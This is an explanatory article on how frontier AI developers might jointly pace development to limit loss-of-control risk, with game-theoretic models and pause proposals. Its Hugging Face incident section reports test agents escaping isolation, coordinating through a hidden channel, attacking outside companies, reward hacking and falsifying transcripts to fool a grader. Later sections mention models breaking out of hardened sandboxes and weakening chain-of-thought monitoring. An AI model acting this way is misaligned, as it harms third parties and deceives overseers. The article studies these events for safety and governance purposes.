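# Industry-wide coordination among frontier AI developers on loss-of-control risk

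## Frontier developers, loss of control and AI that does AI research

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. During 2026, the leaders of several of them began to argue publicly that the industry should jointly limit how fast those models improve. A central reason was the risk of loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system whose actions matter. Coordination here means that rivals make their own conduct depend on common rules, measures or checks. By early December 2026, the companies had published proposals and some internal data but had not agreed on a common limit.

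### Who the developers are and how they make a model

The group of frontier developers is small, but its boundary is vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted four leading companies in September: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI. A slightly wider count includes Meta, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list among the six signatories of a White House accord that month. (The sixth, Nvidia, is best known for the chips the others use to train their models.) *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 "employees of frontier AI companies", draws the group more widely still, since its signers include the chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines. Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers in China trail the American companies,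 and he thinks an American slowdown has to fit within that lead.

A company makes a model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, a program with a vast number of adjustable values processes a very large body of text and other data. At each point it assigns probabilities to what might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the values slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. With enough text, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming, because these help it predict the next word. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes this process as training a compressor, since text that a program predicts well takes less space to store. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts.

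The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader (often another AI model) scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless. Reinforcement learning also strengthens a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, and prepares it to work as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer by itself.

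Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line at either stage. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed", and he calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. Reinforcement learning adds a hazard, because a grader can only reward what it measures. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an old example of what researchers call reward hacking, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle round collecting the same targets and never finished the race.

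### Loss of control, misuse and malfunction

In misuse, a person who wants to do harm gets help from an AI system, which may work exactly as that person wishes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) traces misuse and loss of control to different causes. He writes that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on what safeguards its developer built and how the developer tested them. Loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trained the model, how well people can see what the model is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

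Neither an ordinary malfunction nor a loss of control requires bad intent, but a malfunction is a failure of competence, such as a chatbot giving the wrong date or a program crashing. Once people notice the fault, they can correct it without the system working against them. In a loss of control, the system may be skilfully pursuing a goal that nobody set, and that skill makes the problem hard to notice or stop. Better models should therefore malfunction less often, but any loss of control over them would do more damage.

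The categories overlap at the edges. Pachocki expects the line between misuse and autonomous action to blur, because an agent trained and instructed to do something criminal may go on to do worse things than its operator intended. Loss of control also comes in degrees. A company that can switch a system off may not know for a week that it should, and during that week its control is not reliable in the sense of the definition.

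To reduce the risk of losing control, developers try to align models, which means making them "try to do the right thing" by human standards, in Pachocki's phrase. In case alignment fails, they also restrict what a model can reach (containment) and watch what it does (monitoring). A significant incident usually happens only when both alignment and these safeguards fail.

### When AI builds the next AI

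Automated AI research means using AI systems instead of people to develop better AI. The work includes writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next, and a company can automate some of these tasks without automating them all. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. A company could have AI do nearly all its programming without starting such a loop, as long as its researchers still chose the experiments and developing each new model depended on their decisions.

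Anthropic and OpenAI both regard recursive self-improvement as near. Amodei wrote in September that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Pachocki reported a "strong expectation", based on OpenAI's internal results, that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes AI systems as taking over more of the work of building themselves.

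Part of the worry about oversight is that testing may be too slow to keep up with automated research. Suppose a company needs three months to test a model thoroughly and trains a new generation once a year. It can use the test results to change how it trains the next model. If automated research cuts the interval between generations to six weeks, two more generations will exist by the time the results come in, and the model under test will have helped to build them. Any flaw that affects the tested model's research could by then have passed into one or both of the newer models.

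The company could speed up the testing by having AI do it too, but then people would depend on the systems they are trying to check. Some evidence suggests the checks are getting weaker. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' chains of thought. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

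The speed at which the loop would run is much less certain. Pachocki sees computing power as the main driver of progress. If he is right, automated researchers would still have to wait for hardware to run their experiments, though he expects AI to improve the hardware too. *Pacing the Frontier* also acknowledges that the size of the acceleration is hard to predict. The most direct outside study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from AI models. METR had extensive access, but much of what it saw could be interpreted in several ways, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

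Much depends on whether safety work speeds up along with the rest of AI research. Pachocki wants the automated researchers to work on alignment and monitoring, and notes that past advances in those areas were tied to general progress in AI. He also concedes that alignment may not improve fast enough to stay ahead.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran several models through ExploitGym, a hard cybersecurity test in which an agent must find a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. By OpenAI's count, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have had no solution.

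Roughly 1,200 of the agents got around the isolation by finding a shared channel, which they used as a message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. Agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and then into part of OpenAI's research network. Nobody had asked them to attack any of these targets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eleven days after the agents set up the board, and the company connected the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion a day later.

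OpenAI brought in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed a motive from the agents' written reasoning. Many agents had been given impossible tasks and had worked out how to produce the answers by cheating. They expected the automated grader to check how they had got the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it and went into Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. The version of the grader that OpenAI was using made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions as a motive, but agrees that reasoning about the grader kept many agents going.

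Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but that over 90% of the 533 active on the board while it was gathering pace quickly joined in anyway. Some agents refused. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that a handful considered alerting OpenAI but none did. The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. The falsification was small in scale and, as far as the agents' reasoning showed, meant to deceive the grader rather than people.

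OpenAI named four patterns behind the behaviour: reward hacking, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. It found that a training run that contributed to the main model had reinforced similar cheating. Its oversight had also failed. One team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp what it meant.

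OpenAI ran the test without many of the protections around its public products, so one could read the incident as a failure of safeguards. It found that the full ChatGPT set-up could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after the event and had improved its monitors in hindsight, so they are weaker evidence about misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet. Nor would better safeguards remove the tendencies that training had produced.

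The outside inquiry lasted only six days and mostly covered 7 to 13 July. It left out the earlier episodes in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's network. Because there was so much material, the investigators relied on AI agents to read it, and Axios reports that the agents sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" showing that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. The description seems fair, because people did stop the agents, but only after days in which no one at the company understood what the agents were doing. One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, in their personal view, the incident might be the last such warning.

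Rival companies had reason to treat the OpenAI incident as their problem too, because they use similar training methods and had seen similar behaviour. Amodei acknowledged less severe incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere, and argued that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) described AI companies in general as unable to guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

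The victim was also a third party, so one developer's precautions would not have protected it from another developer's agents. OpenAI expected many other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet. His forecast depends on his view of how fast capabilities are growing.

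### From shared alarm to coordination

Developers' shared alarm does not yet amount to coordination in the sense used here. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning after the incident, but it made that decision independently of its competitors. The leaders of SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace within nine hours of its appearance, but made no commitments. The White House accord comes closer to coordination because its signatories accepted the same voluntary steps on internal controls and outside audits (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

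A clear case of coordination would be two rivals each agreeing not to exceed a certain level of capability until a stated safeguard works, provided the other does the same and someone can check. They might do this by contract, through matching public commitments or under a law that binds them both. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the industry's own proposals rely on mutual collaboration and, to an extent, on government regulation.

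### Timeline, August to December 2026

- 4 August: AI companies and the US government meet at the White House and settle on a voluntary framework for frontier models, as Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports.
- 26 August: OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports on the Hugging Face incident.
- 6 September: Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.
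- 12 September: Amodei publishes his plan for pacing the frontier, and the leaders of three rival companies endorse it.
- Later in September: Anthropic proposes three public measurements of AI development and releases its own figures.
- 29 September: six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 5 November: METR publishes its assessment of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic.
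- 22 November: Pachocki publishes OpenAI's pretraining results and proposes the measure as a basis for shared safety standards.
- 24 November: Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's figure has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025.
- By 30 November: Amodei outlines five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
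- 4 December: Kaplan publishes Anthropic's pretraining loss curve and sets out the measure's drawbacks as a basis for limits.

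## Why one company's restraint may not be enough

In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that technical work inside individual labs "will not be enough" and that the industry also needs shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Such calls rest on four premises: making powerful AI safe takes time, a company that takes the time loses ground to its competitors, those competitors will not wait for it, and if one of them loses control of a system, the harm falls on everyone, including the careful company. If all four hold, a company that slows down alone falls behind and becomes little safer.

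### The premises and the objections to them

Safety work uses computing power as well as staff time. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended its automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors.

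One can accept this and still deny that development has to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in mid-August that the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Pachocki considered a different argument, that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted, he called this the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, but said it must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

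Anthropic's position looked weaker on 1 September, when the company disclosed that it too had paused some training and cybersecurity testing, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. The argument from defence is harder to dismiss, but it only works if the defending systems are themselves aligned, and much of the time needed is spent establishing that they are.

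A company that delays may not lose its position. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list the usual advantages of being first: early access to scarce talent, data and hardware, and customers who find it a nuisance to switch. They concede that these advantages may be small in AI. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better.

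Being early did not secure OpenAI's lead, which gives the doubters some support. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, but Liu Xiaojie's article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), puts its revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $6.7 billion, against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic. But a company that has been overtaken has good reason to fear a delay, and automated AI research could make leads more durable, because the company with the best model would also have the best researcher. Askell and colleagues expected the gaps between companies to widen if progress became extremely rapid.

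The claim that rivals will not wait does not hold in every industry. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not compete by abandoning safety tests. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, lawsuits and customers penalize drug companies for their failures. They found these pressures weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge whether a model is safe, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to discourage the worst outcomes. Governments may not make up for these weaker pressures. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

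Economists call harm to an outsider such as Hugging Face an externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it because someone else suffers the harm. A larger-scale loss of control would also hurt the company responsible, along with its staff and investors, which gives even a selfish company a reason to be careful. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is and how much it expects to gain by racing.

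### A two-company example

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is for each company, counting both profit and safety. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, if company B slows, company A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does better by racing whatever B does, so racing is its dominant strategy. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1, although both could have had 3 by slowing. More trust would not help them, because even a company that is certain its rival will slow prefers to race. They need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing.

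Now suppose that a company racing alone risks a catastrophe that would harm it too, which lowers its payoff from 4 to 2.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A now prefers to slow as well, since 3 beats 2. If B races, A still prefers to race. Both slowing and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, because neither company gains by switching alone. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B slowing. Slowing is worth 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so A does better by slowing when *p* is above one half. Each company then needs only assurance that the other will probably slow, and no penalty for racing is necessary. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to go off alone after a hare.

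Which of the two fits AI depends largely on how dangerous the companies believe racing is. Suppose a company that races alone gets 4 if all goes well and 0 after a catastrophe, while slowing together gives each company 3 and removes the danger. Racing alone then has the lower expected payoff if the company puts the chance of catastrophe above one in four. If it values a catastrophe at −4 instead of 0, that threshold falls to one in eight.

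OpenAI's leaders have described preferences that would suit a Stag Hunt. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, wrote on 30 November that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Their statement shows how bad they think a loss of control would be, but not how likely they think it is. A company may dread a catastrophe and still trust its own engineers to avoid one.

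One company that would race regardless is enough to undermine the others' confidence that their restraint will be matched. Suppose A would get 2 from racing alone, but B is less worried about loss of control and expects 4. B races whatever A does, so A races too, and both end up with 1. Public statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that they are closer to the Stag Hunt, in which each would hold back if the other did, than to the Prisoner's Dilemma. But each would have to believe this about the other and about every other developer near the frontier.

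### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues put the same reasoning in general form. Let *a* be a company's payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it defects alone and *d* when both defect. To cooperate, in their sense, is to keep up an acceptable level of spending on safety, and the companies can go on competing in everything else. A company should cooperate when

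*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

They draw five conditions from this inequality. The table applies each one to the Stag Hunt above, where a company will slow only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to slow too.

| Condition | What it means | Change in the example | Trust then needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The company thinks its rival likely to cooperate | *p* rises | Still above 50%, but easier to reach |
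| Shared upside | Cooperating together pays well | *a* rises from 3 to 4 | Above 33% |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs little | *b* rises from 0 to 0.5 | Above 33% |
| Low advantage | Defecting alone gains little | *c* falls from 2 to 1 | Above 33% |
| Shared downside | Defecting together is bad for both | *d* falls from 1 to 0.5 | Above 33% |

If everyone shares the downside of a catastrophe, the payoff for mutual racing ought to fall too, but the second table left it at 1. On the other hand, Askell and colleagues expect a close race to make cooperation harder, because a company that defects has more to gain. If the lone racer's payoff were 2.9 instead of 2, each company would have to be about 91% sure that the other would cooperate for cooperation to be its better choice.

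Trust also reinforces itself. A company that shows what it is doing gives its rival a reason to cooperate, though a visible breach undermines that. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward good conduct and retaliate against bad, so Askell and colleagues regard a model in which they interact only once as too pessimistic. But they warn that if AI progress is very rapid, companies may interact too few times for this to work. They also assume in their model that everyone can tell cooperation from defection. In practice, a company can cut its safety work by a tenth, or misjudge how much it needs, and its rivals may disagree about whether it has defected.

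### A model of the race

In the two-company example, a developer either slows or races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number *n* of teams, each of which chooses how much safety to give up. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

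A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill determines who wins the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

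When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or total safety if that comes to 1 or more. Safety falls as the number of teams grows because a small cut in precautions improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, while the extra risk matters to the team only if it wins. Each team wins with probability 1/*n*, so the risk deters it less in a larger field.

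Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race safer, contrary to the general rule, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams skimp on safety under those conditions and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

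In this model, teams are usually safer, and never at greater risk, when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. When every team knows every team's capability, the leading team takes precautions only up to the size of its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so runs a 70% risk of disaster. Knowing only one's own capability is usually safer than knowing everyone's, but it can be more dangerous when enmity and the importance of skill are both low.

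The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot make agreements, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to run. This result therefore does not necessarily count against the capability data that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish. Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy can hinder trust, and that coordination could move the teams away from the equilibrium. A company that wants assurance mainly needs to know what precautions its rival is taking, and knowing exactly how far ahead the rival is may only make it more anxious to catch up.

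The model also differs from the present situation in ways that could make the real risk higher or lower. It assumes one race with one winner, whereas frontier developers overtake each other repeatedly. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down by the same amount, although some safety work makes a product better. In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the reasoning about why having many competitors and a narrow lead discourages caution does not depend on them.

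### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI twice paused some of its own work in 2026, which no company would do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed that work in stages. On 18 August it announced that it had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, as did many tasks involving Astra, a new model that OpenAI thought might have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The company did not mention a halt to pretraining in the announcement.

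OpenAI said that securing its research had brought "great cost and delays", but gave no dollar figure. The effect on its products was limited at first. Altman said new models would still arrive soon and the pause would affect later releases, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, and that demand was so heavy that it stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan.

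Anthropic, the main rival, did not announce a matching pause in August, though its own partial halts became public two weeks later. Fortune (2026) described the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers to a better model. It also reported that some in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. If so, the pauses were a loose joint response, although neither company had made its pause conditional on the other's.

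In the second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped both training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped the isolated environment where it was training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the halt from 20 September to 1 October. An Associated Press report, KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, places the decision slightly later, within hours of OpenAI's disclosure on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again.

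OpenAI used the interruption to change how it works. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a new offline training environment, which the company tested by having its strongest models attack it. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. This is decent evidence that safety work takes time, since OpenAI had already spent much of the summer strengthening the same kind of defences.

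Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", again without giving a figure, and argued for shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting earlier in September, Altman had already discussed the idea of a voluntary joint pause with rivals, but agreement looked difficult. OpenAI then paused training alone. It signed the White House accord while its training was still halted, but the accord set no common pace. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* still described how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree on a pace.

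At least one of OpenAI's rivals has also held back. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment.

These decisions do not refute the wider argument, because they were short-lived and partly in each company's own interest. A developer whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has good reason to stop them whatever its competitors do. Pressure from staff can also push a company to act. Andrew Freedman, who heads the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without the August pause. Neither company has yet shown that it would wait for many months while a competitor pulled ahead.

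Outsiders also had trouble telling why OpenAI paused in August. Liu reports that some commentators suspected the pause was marketing, and one wondered whether other labs would now blame safety whenever a training run went badly. Such suspicion makes a voluntary pause less useful as a signal, because a rival that thinks OpenAI stopped over a disappointing model learns nothing about whether it would stop when its model was good.

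### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that competition can lower safety standards but believes it can also raise them. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a company adopts a responsible practice and shows that it works, which puts pressure on others to match it. Competitors can copy the company's published safety techniques. Good practices attract talented staff, and detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry.

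Amodei's evidence comes from recruiting. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. When a candidate accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided it. He says that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

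In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this amounts to moving some of the payoff from the lone racer to the company that slows down. Any shift of more than one point would make slowing the better choice whatever the rival did, so the companies would not need an agreement. With a shift of 1.5 points, for example, the lone racer would get 2.5 and the company that slowed would get 1.5.

It is hard to judge from Amodei's account whether recruiting has anything like that force. He names no practice in that passage and gives no count of cases in which a competitor changed its conduct, and a company can be "much more interested" in something without adopting it. Freedman's remark about departing researchers offers some independent support, since it suggests that staff can punish a company for carelessness. I expect the mechanism to work best for practices that barely slow development. It is less likely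 to persuade a company to accept a long delay, because many of the same recruits and customers want the most capable model.

Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to raise its competitors' safety standards, but that its lead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to lead the race on safety, and so induces its competitors to run both races. He considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he does not think spreading them justifies faster progress. He also points out that, by Amodei's own admission, a company can still raise others' standards without being in front.

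Mowshowitz likes the recruiting effect and thinks it usually does good, but he is wary of treating it as evidence. People who want jobs at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so its competitors may overestimate how much recruits care. Even a false impression might raise standards just as well while it lasted.

The disagreement depends mainly on how much Anthropic's position at the front speeds up the field, which nobody has measured. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not. Amodei no longer relies on example alone to set the pace, since he also calls for laws that would bind every frontier developer in the essay where he defends the race to the top.

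## Pausing, pacing and conditional limits: what has been proposed

A pause is a halt to some or all training or testing, either for a set time or until a condition is met. Pacing means slowing how fast capabilities improve, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. A conditional limit is a capability level that developers agree not to pass until they have shown that a stated safeguard works.

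People often use "slowing down" to mean pausing, pacing or conditional limits. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, for example, uses the phrase for slower progress in general, a shift of effort towards less dangerous work, and a halt on whole categories of work until people can be confident that they are safe. These differences matter most when a model is ready before its safeguards.

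### One model under three rules

Suppose developers measure capability on a shared scale. On 1 January a company's best model scores 60. The company begins training a successor that will gain 6 points a month, so it should reach 72 on 1 March and go on sale soon afterwards. The safeguard is a monitoring system that must catch 99% of the acts of sabotage that outside testers plant in the model's work.

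A six-month pause stops the training at once, and the training then resumes on 1 July and finishes on 1 September. If the companies instead agree on a pace of 2 points a month, training never stops but takes until 1 July. A conditional limit at 70 lets the company train at full speed until the model reaches 70, on about 20 February. What happens next depends on the monitoring system.

| Rule | Model reaches 72 if the monitor passes on 1 February | Model reaches 72 if the monitor is still failing in December |
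|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 March | 1 March |
| Six-month pause | 1 September | 1 September |
| Pacing at 2 points a month | 1 July | 1 July |
| Conditional limit at 70 | 1 March | Not that year |

The pause and the pacing rule give the same date in both columns. They allow more time for safety work, but the company goes ahead with the model even if that work fails. The conditional limit causes no delay when the safeguard is ready, but could delay the company by years when it is not. The test therefore matters far more under the conditional limit, and the company has a strong reason to want an easy one.

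A pause can also have a condition. When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, it promised to resume only once it was confident in its new safeguards. That was still a pause, because it halted an activity regardless of the level the models had reached. Under a conditional limit at 70, the company could keep training cheaper or more specialised models that stayed below 70.

Whether a pace counts as slow depends on the comparison. Two points a month is a third of what the imagined company could manage, but it would be an acceleration if the company had gained one point a month the year before. Some supporters of pacing want this kind of slowdown. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, who signed the employees' letter of July 2026, as saying that he and most of the signers he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even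 today's".

A rule's effect also depends on whether it covers training or only release. If it covered only release, the company could finish its model on 1 March and use it for internal research the same day. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI, so a rule covering only release would not have applied to them.

### The two proposals of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by all key developers, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. The signers included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart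 Russell, as well as Elon Musk.

The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause of at least six months on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", not on AI development in general. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The letter gave no way of measuring whether a new system was more powerful than GPT-4, and no test that the protocols had to pass before training resumed. None of the leading developers paused.

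Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed something closer to a standing procedure later that year. Their paper *Coordinated Pausing* sets out five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of these tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause related work.
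4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only once they meet certain safety thresholds.

A test result triggers the pause, so nobody has to decide in advance when it should happen. Today, a company that finds a dangerous capability may fear that reporting it will mean stopping alone. Under the third step, its rivals stop too, so it roughly keeps its competitive position.

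Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a coordinated pause. In the first, developers would pause voluntarily, under public pressure. In the second, they would bind themselves by a collective agreement. In the third, they would all use the same auditor, and a finding against one model would pause work at every company. In the fourth, the law would require both the tests and the pause. They thought the idea promising but warned of practical and legal obstacles, above all competition law.

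The industry was far from such a scheme in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused, but neither pause obliged a rival to stop. A procedure that begins with a failed test also assumes that the test is safe to run. In the Hugging Face incident, the models escaped during a test of dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's alarm went off only after they had attacked another company.

### The employees' letter

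In July 2026, over a thousand employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement more cautious than either 2023 proposal. The signers do not ask anyone to slow down. They say that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", and that the world lacks the tools to do so. Their only request is for the US government to back an international effort to create those tools, so that people can deliberately set the pace of automated AI development.

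Fortune (2026) found the language careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the political setting might explain it. In the preceding two months, the Trump administration, acting under few published rules, had restricted several frontier models. Anthropic had to suspend two models entirely for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of one of its own.

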